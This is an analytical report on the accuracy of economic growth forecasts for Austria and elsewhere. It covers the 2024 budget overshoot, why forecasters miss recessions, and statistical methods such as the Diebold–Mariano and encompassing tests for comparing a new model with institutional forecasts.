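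WIFO's 35 forecasts also provide much less information than 35 independent forecasts would, because they all concern the same four outcomes. If WIFO judged one year better than its rivals did, it would do better against them in up to nine forecasts. Scheiblecker concedes in a footnote that statistical significance is hard to establish over such a short period. Schuster's evaluations for the Fiscal Advisory Council, which cover the same six forecasters from 2005, are a better basis for a ranking.

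The three Austrian institutions lead the three international ones by a larger margin, 0.2 to 0.5 points. Part of this lead comes from differences in the mix of forecast horizons. WIFO and the IHS normally each publish nine forecasts of a given year within the study's window, while the IMF and the OECD each publish five. The earliest forecast, usually among the least accurate, therefore counts for a ninth of WIFO's average and a fifth of the IMF's.

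The error sizes that Fortin and colleagues published for 1995–2017 allow a rough estimate of how much this matters. If forecasts made in the autumn or December two years before are as inaccurate as those made the following March, a forecaster with WIFO's usual errors would have an MAE of 0.80 when publishing on all nine dates and 0.88 when publishing only in March and September. Since errors were larger in 2021–24, the mix of horizons could explain about 0.1 of the 0.5-point gap between WIFO and the IMF. It explains little of the gap between WIFO and the Commission, which published almost as often.

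Publication dates within the year also matter. Scheiblecker did not adjust for them, but suggests that the IMF may have gained from publishing late. That could apply in spring, when the IMF's April forecast follows the institutes' March one. But for Austria the study groups the IMF's October forecast with the institutes' December forecasts, which drew on two more months of data.

The largest errors suggest that much of the difference came from forecasts for 2022, when the international bodies' worst forecasts were about twice as far off as those of WIFO and the IHS. For 2021 the IHS and the IMF shared the smallest worst error. For 2024 all six forecasters had similar worst errors, and the IHS had the smallest. Local knowledge may have helped in 2022, but one good year in four is weak evidence of a lasting advantage.

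Scheiblecker leaves out 2020 because its errors would dominate the averages, as Celasun and colleagues left out 2009. The pandemic still affects the comparison, because the December 2019 forecasts for 2021 stay in. But leaving out 2020 removes the most interesting differences between the forecasters. In June 2020, when they all knew about the virus, their forecasts for the year were still up to two percentage points apart.

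### Germany and the euro area

To see whether the errors were specific to Austria, Scheiblecker compares them with errors for Germany and the euro area over the same years.

| Forecasts for | Forecaster | MAE | RMSE | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | German Council of Economic Experts | 1.0 | 1.5 | 3.9 |
| Germany | Deutsche Bundesbank | 1.1 | 1.5 | 3.3 |
| Germany | ifo Institute | 1.2 | 1.7 | 4.0 |
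| Germany | IfW Kiel | 1.3 | 1.8 | 3.8 |
| Germany | Joint Economic Forecast | 1.4 | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| Germany | IMF | 1.1 | 1.4 | 3.0 |
| Germany | OECD | 1.1 | 1.5 | 3.2 |
| Germany | European Commission | 1.2 | 1.6 | 3.3 |
| Euro area | IMF | 0.6 | 0.9 | 3.9 |
| Euro area | OECD | 0.8 | 1.2 | 4.1 |
| Euro area | European Central Bank | 0.8 | 1.3 | 4.0 |
| Euro area | European Commission | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.1 |

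The German institutes' average MAE was 1.2 points, almost the same as the Austrian institutions' for Austria. Scheiblecker says the international organisations predicted German growth more accurately than the German institutes did, the reverse of the Austrian result. This comparison is based on the largest errors, each of which reflects a single forecast. The German Council of Economic Experts, a body of government advisers, had the lowest MAE even though it made the second-largest single error.

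The Council's figure also needs a caveat because it covers only 16 forecasts, or four per year, while other bodies with two rounds a year have five. The Council probably published no forecasts two years ahead, which are the hardest to make.

Average errors were clearly smaller for the euro area. The largest errors, about 4 points, mostly come from the December 2019 forecasts for 2021. Scheiblecker explains the low averages by noting that forecasters had started from similar growth rates everywhere, and in 2023 and 2024 the euro area grew while Germany and Austria, with their large industrial sectors, stayed in recession. Errors for individual countries also partly cancel out in the total for twenty countries.

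The IMF had the highest MAE for Austria and the lowest for the euro area. This may be partly because it updates its euro area forecast four times a year but its Austrian forecast only twice.

Fortin and colleagues found that, in the years before the pandemic, errors in forecasting EU growth explained most of the year-ahead errors for Austria. This applies less to 2023 and 2024, when a good forecast for the euro area would have been much less help because Austria did worse than the rest. A correct forecast for German industry might have been more useful, but the German institutes did not have one either.

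### The argument over the budget

The Austrian government based its 2024 budget on WIFO's forecast of October 2023. Finance minister Gunter Mayr told parliament's upper house that his ministry relies on WIFO for its tax estimates and checks them against the IHS (Bundesrat, 2024). When the deficit turned out much larger than planned, Chancellor Karl Nehammer blamed the economists, arguing that the government had misjudged how much it could spend because their forecasts had been too optimistic for too long.

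WIFO's director, Gabriel Felbermayr, answered at a workshop in June 2025. "In a way, Nehammer was right," he said, according to vol.at's *Wifo-Boss*, but he also called the criticism "absurd". He said that the forecasters had always stressed how uncertain their figures were, and that politicians had chosen not to build a larger safety margin into the budget. Felbermayr distinguished risks that economists can calculate from "radical uncertainty", such as the date of the next financial crisis. He also complained that Austria's first estimates of industrial production need more revision than Germany's. A director of Statistics Austria replied that Austria's tax authorities deliver their data later than Germany's.

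In September 2024 Mayr's predecessor, Magnus Brunner, still expected a deficit of 2.7 percent of GDP, according to the opposition politician Gerhard Kaniak in the lower house's record, Nationalrat (2024). The deficit is now 4.6 percent in the economics ministry's table. Kaniak also said Brunner had given the rule that two points less growth add about one point to the deficit. By that rule, the growth forecast error of 1.9 to 2.4 points added 1.0 to 1.2 points to the deficit, between half and two-thirds of the overshoot.

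By this rough calculation, a good part of the difference came from the government's own decisions. The Budgetdienst notes, for example, that the government extended electricity subsidies and energy tax cuts, raised a climate payment to households, and adopted a housing package after drawing up the budget. Floods added further costs, while higher wage tax revenue offset some of the extra spending.

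The government had also received warnings. *Milliardensuche im Staatshaushalt* (News, 2024) reports that in April 2024 the Fiscal Advisory Council's president, Christoph Badelt, predicted a deficit of 3.4 percent, while Brunner pointed to estimates of 2.5 to 2.9 percent. Kaniak accused Brunner of holding to 2.7 percent in September, a day after research institutes had cut their growth forecasts. In another extract from the same debate (Nationalrat, 2024), Mayr replied that WIFO's October forecast could not have been available in mid-September. That is a fair point about the WIFO forecast, but it does not address Badelt's warning in April. By November the ministry expected 3.3 percent and the Fiscal Advisory Council 3.9 percent, which the Budgetdienst considered the upper limit but which also proved too low.

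Ertl and colleagues, writing for the Vienna Chamber of Labour, which represents employees, blame how politicians use forecasts. In their view, the deficit arose because the government treated a single number as safe to plan on. They want the public to judge forecasts more by whether they get the general direction right and improve decisions than by how close they come. The Chamber has a stake in the matter because unions and employers used the same 1.2 percent forecast in the autumn 2023 wage talks, and some economists have criticised the resulting pay rises as excessive. Both sides of those talks also sit on WIFO's governing bodies.

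Their point about single numbers is sound, but the forecast would have failed even the softer standard, because it predicted growth in a year when GDP fell. Their suggestion to publish a measure of uncertainty is more useful. Ertl and colleagues mention an index based on how often newspapers write about uncertain economic policy, but a finance ministry cannot work out from a high reading how much money to set aside.

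Past forecast errors show how uncertain a growth forecast is. WIFO's September forecasts for the next year had an RMSE of 1.38 percentage points in 1995–2017. By Brunner's rule, an error of that size changes the deficit by about 0.7 percent of GDP, or 3.4 billion euros in 2024. Anyone drawing up the budget could have made this calculation in 2023, which supports Felbermayr. But a warning that growth is uncertain suggests that it could turn out higher or lower than forecast, whereas WIFO had to lower its forecasts two years in a row.

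### The forecasts for 2025 and 2026

In spring 2025, by contrast, the institutes were too pessimistic about that year's growth. In December 2024 WIFO had expected growth of 0.6 percent and the IHS 0.7 percent. By spring WIFO expected GDP to fall by 0.3 percent and the IHS by 0.2 percent, and vienna.at reported their warning that an escalating tariff conflict with the United States could lead to a fourth year of recession. They raised their forecasts in June. Growth was 0.7 percent in the first full accounts, according to trend.at's *Österreichs Wirtschaft wuchs 2025 weniger als gedacht* (2026).

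The December forecasts were thus almost exact, while the spring forecasts, made with three more months of data, were about a percentage point too low. The December forecasts were accurate partly by luck. WIFO's forecast assumed unchanged policies and therefore no savings package, as slides by Felbermayr note, but the government then cut the deficit. The spring forecasts started from the first figure of −1.2 percent for 2024. That figure was later revised upward, which suggests that the economy was in better shape than the forecasters could see.

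Data revisions also affected the forecasts for 2026. The IHS raised its forecast in June because growth around the turn of the year had been stronger than it had thought. *Iran-Krieg wirkt konjunkturell nach* (Bonin, Ertl and colleagues, 2026) assumed that the United States and Iran would keep to their agreement to end the war and reopen the Strait of Hormuz, and that oil would cost 85 dollars a barrel on average. The strait was still closed in October. The IHS kept its growth forecast but raised its inflation forecast for 2027 from 2.3 to 2.8 percent. This fits its June simulation, in which an oil price of 120 dollars added 0.9 percentage points to inflation in 2027 and lowered GDP by only 0.2 percent.

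The IHS had also expected GDP to stagnate in the second and third quarters. GDP fell by 0.2 percent in the second and rose by 0.2 percent in the third, as trend.at's *Wirtschaft wächst im dritten Quartal um 0,2 %* (2026) reported on 3 December. Compared with a year earlier, GDP was 1.3 percent higher in the first quarter and 0.6 percent higher in each of the next two. If it grows by another 0.2 percent in the fourth quarter, it will end the year about 0.5 percent higher, and growth for 2026 as a whole will be about 0.75 percent.

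The current forecasts from WIFO (0.9 percent) and the IHS (0.8 percent) would then be close to the outcome. WIFO's October 2024 forecast of 1.5 percent would be twice the outcome. In the BMWET comparison from June 2026, the six institutions' forecasts for the year range from 0.6 to 0.9 percent. The IMF's forecast of 0.8 percent dates from November 2025, before the war began, and may prove as accurate as any of those made after it began.

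## Why growth is overpredicted in recessions and underpredicted in booms

In its first forecasts for 2024, WIFO predicted that Austria's economy would grow, but GDP fell. Such errors are common, and economists at the IMF have counted how often they happen around the world. The count is high, but even the best possible forecasts would have missed most recessions a year ahead, so other evidence is needed to show where forecasters go wrong.

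### The record on recessions

Prakash Loungani, an IMF economist, compared Consensus forecasts for 1989–98 with outcomes in *How Accurate Are Private Sector Forecasts* (2001). The paper concludes that "the record of failure to predict recessions is virtually unblemished". Loungani gave the figures behind that conclusion in a newspaper article, *The Arcane Art of Predicting Recessions* (2000). Private forecasters had predicted, a year in advance, two of the 60 recessions around the world in the 1990s. In a letter for the San Francisco Fed (2002), Loungani and Bharat Trehan counted 72 recessions in data up to 1999. In April of the year before, the consensus forecast was for growth in all but two cases, Russia and Ukraine in 1996.

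*How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018) covers 63 countries over 1992–2014 and adds the IMF's forecasts. It defines a recession as a calendar year in which GDP fell. By that definition, 153 of the 1,306 country-years, or 12 percent, were recessions.

| Forecast made in | Recessions missed, Consensus / IMF | Average error in recessions (points), Consensus / IMF | False alarms, Consensus / IMF |
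|---|---|---|---|
| April, year before | 148 / 147 | −5.9 / −5.9 | 8 / 14 |
| October, year before | 139 / 136 | −4.8 / −5.2 | 18 / 11 |
| April, same year | 69 / 72 | −2.0 / −1.9 | 27 / 24 |
| October, same year | 35 / 40 | −0.4 / −0.5 | 33 / 27 |

Forecasters did notice something was wrong. Between April and October of the year before, they lowered the Consensus forecast in 134 of the 153 cases, but rarely by enough.

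A count of missed recessions can include small forecast errors. In 48 of the 153 recessions GDP fell by less than 1 percent, so a forecast of slight growth could be nearly right and still count as a miss. This matters for the October forecasts, but not for those made in April of the year before, which were almost six percentage points too high on average.

By April of the recession year, the Consensus forecast had missed only 24 of the 83 recessions after 2007, compared with 45 of the 70 earlier ones. This apparent improvement may be partly because 40 of the 83 were in 2009, when the slump was obvious by April. The IMF does worse in a wider count reported by BNN Bloomberg (2019), which includes economies as small as Nauru. By the spring of the recession year, the IMF was projecting fewer than a quarter of the slumps that occurred.

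Forecasters also miss booms. An and colleagues define a boom as a year in which growth was more than one standard deviation above the country's average, and they find 175 of them. Forecasts for those years started near the usual average and were still about 1.5 percentage points too low in December.

### Even the best forecast misses this way

Suppose that *F* is the best forecast anyone could make with the information available, and *u* is the part of growth that nobody could have known:

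$$A_t = F_t + u_t$$

The two parts must be uncorrelated, because otherwise the forecaster could use *F* to predict *u* and improve the forecast. The variance of growth is therefore the variance of the forecast plus the variance of the surprise, so even the best forecasts vary less than the outcomes. Let *R* be the share of the variance of growth that the forecast captures, and μ the average growth rate. If both parts follow a normal distribution, the average forecast and the average error in years with a given outcome are

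$$E[F \mid A] = \mu + R\,(A-\mu) \qquad\qquad E[e \mid A] = (1-R)(A-\mu)$$

With average growth of 2 percent and a forecast that captures half the variance, this gives:

| Growth turned out at | Average forecast | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| −2% | 0% | −2 |
| 2% | 2% | 0 |
| 6% | 4% | +2 |

Growth of −2 percent usually results from a weak outlook, which the forecaster saw, combined with unforeseeable bad luck, so the forecast was too high. In a boom, unforeseeable good luck makes the forecast too low. These errors cancel over all years, so the forecasts are unbiased. Sorting the same years by forecast instead of by actual growth removes the pattern. For example, in years with a forecast of 0 percent, growth averages 0 percent.

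The formula also provides a rough check on the recession record. The forecasts made in April of the year before averaged about 3 percent and were 5.85 points too high, so growth in the average recession was about −2.85 percent. If normal growth in this mix of countries is 3.5 percent, that is 6.35 points below normal. The next table gives the share of the variance in growth that ideal forecasts would have captured if they had made the same errors in recessions as the Consensus. The last column gives the share that WIFO and the IHS captured in 1995–2017, estimated from their RMSEs over all years. The estimate uses a standard deviation of growth of 1.67 points, which their Theil's U2 values imply if growth rates two years apart are unrelated.

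| Forecast made in | Share implied by Consensus errors in recessions | Share captured by WIFO and IHS |
|---|---|---|
| Spring, year before | 8% | 0–7% |
| Autumn, year before | 24% | 27–32% |
| Spring, same year | 68% | 76–82% |
| Autumn, same year | 94% | 93% |

The two columns are close, although they come from different countries and calculations. Forecasters with ordinary accuracy and no special weakness in recessions would have produced roughly the record that Loungani found. The actual forecasters may still not have used all the information they had, because a more skilful forecaster might have captured more of the variance in growth at every horizon.

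Even if forecasts were ideal, the average forecast for recession years would decline gradually, because *R* rises as information arrives and the average moves towards the outcome. An and colleagues also plot the average of actual forecasts for these years month by month and take its gradual decline as a clear sign that forecasters adjust too slowly, but the decline alone doesn't show this.

The same reasoning applies to recoveries, which Loungani and Trehan consider much easier to predict. In 26 industrialised countries, forecasts made in April of the year before a recovery averaged 2.1 percent, and actual growth averaged 2.0 percent. Growth of 2 percent is close to normal for these countries, so forecasters could be right by predicting a normal year. Looking only at recovery years also leaves out the years when an expected recovery didn't happen. Loungani and Trehan give the example of Britain,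 where forecasters predicted throughout 1991 that 1992 would be a normal year, but the recession continued for a second year.

### The forecaster's dilemma

A pessimist could take the best forecast every year and subtract 2 percentage points. In the example, the pessimist's forecasts are exactly right on average in years when growth turns out to be −2 percent, but 2 points too low on average over all years. Anyone who examines only the recessions will therefore prefer the pessimist's forecasts to the best ones.

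*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) named this problem and simulated it 10,000 times. The simulated outcome has an average of zero and a standard deviation of one, and a third of its variance is predictable. One forecaster knows the predictable part, another always predicts the average, and an "extremist" knows the predictable part but always adds 2.5 to it.

| Forecaster | MAE, all cases | Mean squared error, all cases | MAE, highest 5% of outcomes | Mean squared error, highest 5% |
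|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 0.64 | 0.67 | 1.35 | 2.12 |
| Always the average | 0.80 | 0.99 | 2.04 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 6.96 | 1.16 | 1.61 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster overall but the best when only extremely high outcomes are counted. An extremist who subtracted 2.5 would likewise do best on extremely low outcomes. Lerch and colleagues find that this problem disappears when outcomes are highly predictable, but year-ahead growth is not highly predictable.

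The effect also appears in real data. Lerch and colleagues compared four statistical models of quarterly US growth from 1985 to 2011, scoring how well each model's whole predicted range of outcomes fit what happened. A model that let volatility change over time scored best overall, but in the weakest tenth of quarters, a simpler model with constant volatility, which generally predicted wider ranges, scored better. When they repeated the exercise for inflation using only high-inflation quarters, all four models appeared to predict inflation better four quarters ahead than for the current quarter, which makes no sense.

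Forecasters who expect to be evaluated only after a disaster have a reason to exaggerate the danger. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) points out that if the disaster does not happen, nobody checks the forecast. An evaluation of recession years alone would, for example, miss the mistaken forecasts for the United States in 2023. In October 2022 Bloomberg Economics put the probability of a recession within twelve months at 100 percent, according to Axios' *Why everyone was so wrong about the 2023 economy* (2023). The consensus estimate was 65 percent for most of 2023, as Carlsson-Szlezak and Swartz (2023) report in *Economic pessimists' bet on a 2023 recession failed*. The economy grew, and forecasters eventually raised their growth forecasts by about two percentage points.

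The remedy is to judge forecasts on all years, or to group the years by something known when the forecast was made. The Mincer–Zarnowitz and efficiency tests do this, but the recession dummy in the Austrian study groups years by something that was not yet known.

If the forecaster publishes probabilities, evaluators who care most about slumps can instead use scores that give more weight to the probabilities of low growth but still count every year. Lerch and colleagues show that such scores rank the extremist last again. However, in their simulations these scores were not consistently better than ordinary ones at detecting the better forecaster. When a sample contains few or no extreme outcomes, the forecaster who gave such outcomes the lowest probability can even get the best score.

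### Signs of a real fault

Forecasters who use new information fully should not be able to predict their own next revision. The economist William Nordhaus proposed a test of this in 1987. An and colleagues apply it by regressing the revision between April and October of the forecast year on the revision before it:

$$r_{\text{Apr–Oct}} = \alpha + \beta\, r_{\text{Oct–Apr}} + \varepsilon$$

For an efficient forecaster β is zero. The estimates, with standard errors in brackets, are as follows.

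| Countries | Consensus | IMF |
|---|---|---|
| All 63 | 0.35 (0.04) | 0.21 (0.04) |
| Advanced | 0.29 (0.04) | 0.09 (0.05) |
| Emerging | 0.38 (0.06) | 0.27 (0.05) |

When the Consensus forecast fell by one point over the winter, it typically fell by another third of a point over the summer. This is better evidence of slow updating than the missed recessions, because the winter revision was public by April. The standard errors may be too small if they ignore shocks that hit many countries at once, as in 2009. The IMF's forecasts for advanced economies come close to passing the test that earlier revisions should not predict later ones, and earlier revisions explain only about 1 percent of the variation in later ones.

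The Consensus may have higher coefficients because it averages many forecasts, not because private economists are slower than the IMF. If each economist sees different imperfect signals about the economy and weighs them correctly, news spreads through the group gradually, and the average forecast adjusts slowly even if no individual does. A reader could still improve the average by moving it further in the direction of its last revision.

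An and colleagues then add a recession dummy and find no significant slowness in recession years. For the Consensus forecast, β falls from 0.35 in other years to 0.09. But the dummy again selects years by their outcome, and even ideal forecasts would tend to fall in years chosen because they ended badly. In their estimates, the Consensus forecast fell by an extra 1.6 points between April and October in recession years, whatever had happened over the winter. So the regression without the dummy is the more reliable test.

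Errors in the same direction year after year are another sign of a fault, provided that the forecaster already knew about the earlier ones. Turner's *Designing fan charts for GDP growth forecasts to better reflect downturn risks* lists the errors in the OECD's spring forecasts of next year's growth in the G7. For 2011–16, 38 of the 42 forecasts were too high. The errors are not independent, so they are much weaker evidence than 42 independent errors would be, and a run picked out afterwards always looks more striking than it is. Still, by spring 2014 the OECD knew that it had overpredicted US growth for three years running, and its forecast for 2015 was again 1.1 points too high. There was no worldwide recession in 2011–16, so missed slumps cannot explain the run. A likelier cause is that the OECD overestimated trend growth.

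Forecasters may also have ignored warning signs. Turner relates the OECD's year-ahead forecast errors for 1981–2015 to indicators that switch on when credit or house prices are unusually high or rising fast. When a domestic indicator was on, the forecasts were usually 0.9 to 2 percentage points more optimistic than at other times. When none was on, the average error in most countries was close to zero.

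These results probably overstate what a forecaster could have known, because Turner chose the indicators for each country partly by how well they had signalled past downturns, including the one in 2008–09. But the link does not depend on that crisis alone, since the effect of the domestic indicators remains large in every country except France when a separate term is added for the 2009 error. Bianchi, Ludvigson and Ma (2022), in *Belief Distortions and Macroeconomic Fluctuations*, reach a similar conclusion using a machine-learning algorithm to work out what public data implied. They find that professional forecasters gave too much weight to their own judgment.

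### Too little information, or too little incentive?

Victor Zarnowitz, who studied forecasts for decades, wrote that predicting a downturn too early "may prove quite costly to the forecaster and his customers" (quoted by Loungani). The private forecaster Gary Shilling said that "whistle-blowers are unemployable". Fear of losing work could explain why forecasters miss recessions and revise their forecasts slowly, since customers and bosses may prefer a forecast that changes smoothly.

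However, IMF economists do not depend on such customers, and their forecasts miss recessions just as often. Private forecasters will also predict a recession when enough of their colleagues do, as they did for the United States in 2023. This suggests that they are reluctant to predict one alone. Loungani and Trehan cite a study of three countries, including the United States, in which the previous month's consensus strongly influenced individual forecasters. Some of that influence is sensible, because the consensus contains information that a single forecaster may lack.

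An and colleagues argue that missed booms point to a lack of information, since forecasters don't lose customers by predicting good times. Fear of giving bad news therefore probably isn't the whole explanation. But even ideal forecasts would miss booms, so these misses can't show whether forecasters lack information or are slow to use it. The predictable revisions indicate that slowness plays some part, though probably a modest one in advanced economies, where earlier revisions of the Consensus forecast explain only 12 percent of the variation in later ones.

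### The most likely outcome is not the average one

In practice, growth falls further in slumps than it rises in booms, although the formula so far has treated good and bad surprises as equally large. In the OECD's year-ahead forecasts for the G7 over 1982–2016, Turner counts 13 errors more than twice the country's RMSE, all of them overpredictions of growth in years when GDP fell. The average error across all the forecasts was −0.6 percentage points.

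When risks are lopsided, the average outcome differs from the most likely one, and a forecaster has to choose which to publish. In the earlier example, with a 10 percent risk of a slump to −3.5 percent, a forecaster who publishes the average, 1.9 percent, will be 0.6 points too low in normal years and 5.4 points too high in slumps, and these errors cancel over time. A forecaster who publishes the most likely figure, 2.5 percent, will be right in normal years and too high in slumps, so the forecasts will be too high on average.

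Actual forecasts look more like the second kind. Dovern and Jannsen (2015), in *Systematic Errors in Growth Expectations over the Business Cycle*, found that forecasters overpredicted growth on average in 19 advanced economies. According to the journal version of their paper, the errors were large and negative in recessions, slightly positive in recoveries and close to zero in expansions. Sorting by outcome does no harm here, because the issue is whether the errors cancel across the groups. They do not, and Dovern and Jannsen conclude that forecasters try to be right if the expansion continues.

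This is defensible if the forecaster says so and also describes the risk of a slump. In May 2008 the OECD described the risks to its forecasts as balanced for five of the G7 countries. It wrote of the United States, "These risks could go either way."

### Fan charts for downturn risk

When no warning indicator is on, Turner's fan chart is symmetric. Its width is based on past errors in such periods, which makes it about a quarter narrower on average than a chart based on all past errors. When an indicator is on, the chart widens on the lower side only.

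The shape comes from joining halves of two normal distributions at the published forecast, with standard deviation σ₁ below it and σ₂ above it. The average outcome is then lower than the published forecast by

$$\text{mode} - \text{mean} = \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\,(\sigma_1 - \sigma_2)$$

Turner takes σ₂ from the errors of safe periods. The regression on the warning indicators gives the gap between mode and mean, and the formula then gives σ₁. In Turner's example of a typical G7 country with a domestic warning, the forecast is 2 percent, σ₁ is 3.0 and σ₂ is 1.3. The average outcome is therefore about 0.6 percent. Growth has a 70 percent chance of falling short of the forecast and a 35 percent chance of being negative. With the symmetric chart, which has the same published forecast but uses 1.3 on both sides, the chance of negative growth would be 6 percent.

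Turner drew the charts for the OECD's May 2008 forecasts for 2009. In charts based on all past errors and no warnings, the 2009 outcome was below the 90 percent range in all seven countries. With domestic warnings added, that range included the outcome for the United States, Canada and Italy, but nothing changed for Japan and Germany, where no domestic indicator gave a warning. With warnings from other countries added as well, the 70 percent range included the outcome in all seven countries.

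Nobody could have drawn those charts in 2008, because they use errors from the whole period, including 2009. When Turner removes the effect of the 2009 error, the outcome stays inside the 90 percent range everywhere except in Germany. This is a fairer test, though the choice of indicators still benefits from hindsight.

The warnings are also a poor guide to timing. Those for the G7 began in 2005 and grew stronger until 2008. Cutting the central forecast at each warning would have made it too pessimistic in some of those years, so Turner recommends using the indicators only to show risk. For governments, the early warnings may have been the most useful, since by 2008 it was too late to restrain lending.

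Some recessions have nothing to do with credit or housing. Turner gives the example of Britain in 1980–81, when high interest rates and a strong pound caused a slump. The OECD's later versions of the chart estimate the probability of a downturn directly, but according to *Calibrating GDP fan charts using probit models*, they still cannot predict atypical downturns, such as one caused by a trade war. The pandemic caused another atypical downturn.

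Fan charts offer a way to avoid the forecaster's dilemma, because evaluators can check them in both good and bad years. Checking the lower edge will take a long time, because a G7 country has had only two or three severe downturns since 1970, by the definition used for Turner's indicators.

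## Testing a new model against an institution's forecasts

Economists regularly report that a new model would have forecast growth better than the IMF or a central bank did. A model can easily do better in such a comparison without being better at forecasting, because the modeller knows when the recessions came and can try many versions before publishing one. The institution had to publish a single number before the outcome was known. A fair test removes these advantages and then checks whether chance could explain any remaining difference in accuracy.

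### Rules to fix in advance

Before running the model, the modeller should write down the measure of growth to forecast, the data vintage that counts as the outcome, the horizon and the loss function. Each choice can change which forecasts appear more accurate when the difference is small, as the revision of Austria's growth figure for 2024 and Baumgartner's results with two loss functions showed. Two options for each choice give 16 possible comparisons, and a modeller who has seen all 16 results will be tempted to publish the most flattering one.

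The model may use only data that the institution had on its cut-off date, which rules out today's figures for past years. *MACROCAST* (Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar, 2026) cites an estimate that revisions to US quarterly GDP growth average more than one percentage point at an annual rate. A model that uses the revised figures may detect the start of a recession months before it appeared in the first estimates.

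For the United States, archives of old vintages solve this problem. The St. Louis Fed's ALFRED and the Philadelphia Fed's Real-Time Data Set contain the statistics as they stood on past dates. The modeller can, for example, estimate the model on the October 1995 vintage, forecast growth in 1996, and then repeat the exercise with the October 1996 vintage. For many other countries the modeller has to collect the old figures from past publications.

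Model settings, like data, can give a forecast information that was not available at the time. If a modeller picks the predictors that worked best over 2000–20, even the forecast for 2001 depends on what happened later. It is safer to choose predictors using an earlier period, keep them fixed and test the model on the years that follow.

The comparison should also include naive forecasts, at least the last known growth rate and the average of past growth, using only data available when the institution made its forecast. If the average also beats the institution, the new model's better result is mostly due to a bad period for the institution. The evaluation should report results both with and without crisis years.

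### How many years a verdict takes

Suppose that the institution has an RMSE of 1.10 percentage points and the new model one of 0.99, an improvement of 10 percent. Their errors are normally distributed around zero and independent from year to year, and the correlation ρ between the two forecasters' errors is 0.8. Let *d* be the institution's squared error minus the model's. Its average and variance are

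$$E[d]=\sigma_I^2-\sigma_M^2 \qquad\qquad \operatorname{Var}(d)=2\left(\sigma_I^4+\sigma_M^4-2\rho^2\sigma_I^2\sigma_M^2\right)$$

With these numbers the average is 0.23 and the standard deviation 1.35, so the expected Diebold–Mariano statistic after *n* years is about

$$\sqrt{n}\times\frac{0.23}{1.35}\approx 0.17\sqrt{n}$$

Over 23 years, roughly the period that Fortin and colleagues studied, the expected statistic is 0.8. Although the model really is better, the test would detect this only about one time in ten. The expected statistic reaches 2 after about 137 years, when the model still has only an even chance of passing. Raising that chance to four in five would take about 270 years of forecasts.

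The number of years depends heavily on the size of the improvement and on how closely the errors move together.

| Improvement in RMSE | Correlation between errors | Years until the expected statistic reaches 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5 | 277 |
| 10% | 0.8 | 137 |
| 10% | 0.96 | 36 |
| 20% | 0.8 | 36 |
| 30% | 0.8 | 19 |

A high correlation between the two forecasts' errors makes a difference in accuracy easier to detect, because shocks that hit both forecasts largely cancel in the difference *d*. But forecasts that similar seldom differ by 10 percent in accuracy. The assumption of normal errors is also optimistic, because real samples contain years like 2009, and a single such year can account for most of the variance of *d*.

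In short samples the Diebold–Mariano test also finds differences too often when none exist. David Harvey, Stephen Leybourne and Paul Newbold proposed the usual correction in 1997:

$$DM^{*}=DM\times\sqrt{\frac{n+1-2h+h(h-1)/n}{n}}$$

Here *h* is the number of steps ahead. For annual growth, *h* is 1 for current-year forecasts and 2 for year-ahead forecasts, whose errors overlap. The evaluator compares the result with Student's *t* distribution with *n* − 1 degrees of freedom, which has fatter tails than the normal distribution. Together the two changes raise the value that the uncorrected statistic must exceed to be significant at the 5 percent level.

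| Years | Current-year forecasts | Year-ahead forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.1 | 4.0 |
| 9 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| 23 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| 137 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The correction prevents false findings but does not make it easier to show that a new model is better. Adding more countries can help, to the extent that their loss differences are independent. When Akgun and colleagues compared the squared errors of the IMF and the OECD, 29 countries provided about as much information as 12 or 13 independent ones. That would reduce the 137 years needed to about 11. A model built only for Austria cannot benefit from this.

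### Useful without winning

Even a forecast that nobody can show to be the better one may prove its worth in an encompassing test. The most useful version here regresses the institution's error on the gap between the two forecasts:

$$A_t-F^{I}_t=\alpha+\lambda\,(F^{M}_t-F^{I}_t)+u_t$$

λ is the model's weight in the best combination of its forecast and the institution's. A value of zero means the model adds nothing to the institution's forecast, while a value of one means users would do best to rely on the model alone.

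In the example, λ is about 0.76. Its expected *t*-statistic is 2.5 after 23 years, compared with 0.8 for the Diebold–Mariano test, and reaches 2 after only about 15 years. The regression is much more powerful because, unlike a comparison of squared errors, it uses the direction of the disagreement. Whenever the model is more optimistic than the institution, the evaluator can see whether growth turned out higher than the institution expected.

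If the new model and the institution instead both had an RMSE of 1.10, with the same error correlation of 0.8, neither would be more accurate, however many years were compared. But the average of their two forecasts would have an RMSE about 5 percent lower than either forecast alone. A modeller who reported only that the new model failed to beat the institution would miss this gain. If the two forecasts are weighted unequally, the weights should be estimated only from years before the one being forecast.

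### Five good years out of nine

*Macroeconomic Forecasting from Input-Output Tables Alone* (Jaraiz, 2026) compares a new model's growth forecasts for Austria with those of the IMF, the OECD, the European Commission, the Consensus, WIFO, the IHS and the OeNB. The model is agent-based, which means it simulates individual participants in the economy, in this case about 2,000 workers who start firms, trade and sometimes go bankrupt. Its main input is an input–output table, which shows what each of 64 industries buys from the others. The program builds an economy that matches the table for one year, then lets it run freely for twelve simulated months. Growth in those months, averaged over about a dozen runs, is the forecast for the following year.

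The model had an MAE of 0.42 percentage points for the five years that Jaraiz classifies as normal (2011 and 2016–19), compared with an average of 0.54 for the seven forecasters. Over all nine years from 2011 to 2019, the model's MAE was 1.22.

These figures use two different outcome series. Jaraiz scores the model against Eurostat data, in which Austria grew by 1.4 percent in 2019, but scores the institutions against revised Statistics Austria data, in which growth was 1.8 percent. A later version, *Input-Output Tables as Sufficient Statistics for Short-Run GDP Forecasting* (Jaraiz and Pinacho, 2026), lists the model's forecast for each year, so the model and the institutions can both be scored against the Statistics Austria data.

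| Forecast | MAE, five "normal" years | MAE, all nine years |
|---|---|---|
| New model | 0.33 | 1.15 |
| Always 2 percent | 0.40 | 0.84 |
| OeNB | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| WIFO | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| OECD | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| IHS | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| European Commission | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Consensus | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| IMF | 0.64 | 0.69 |

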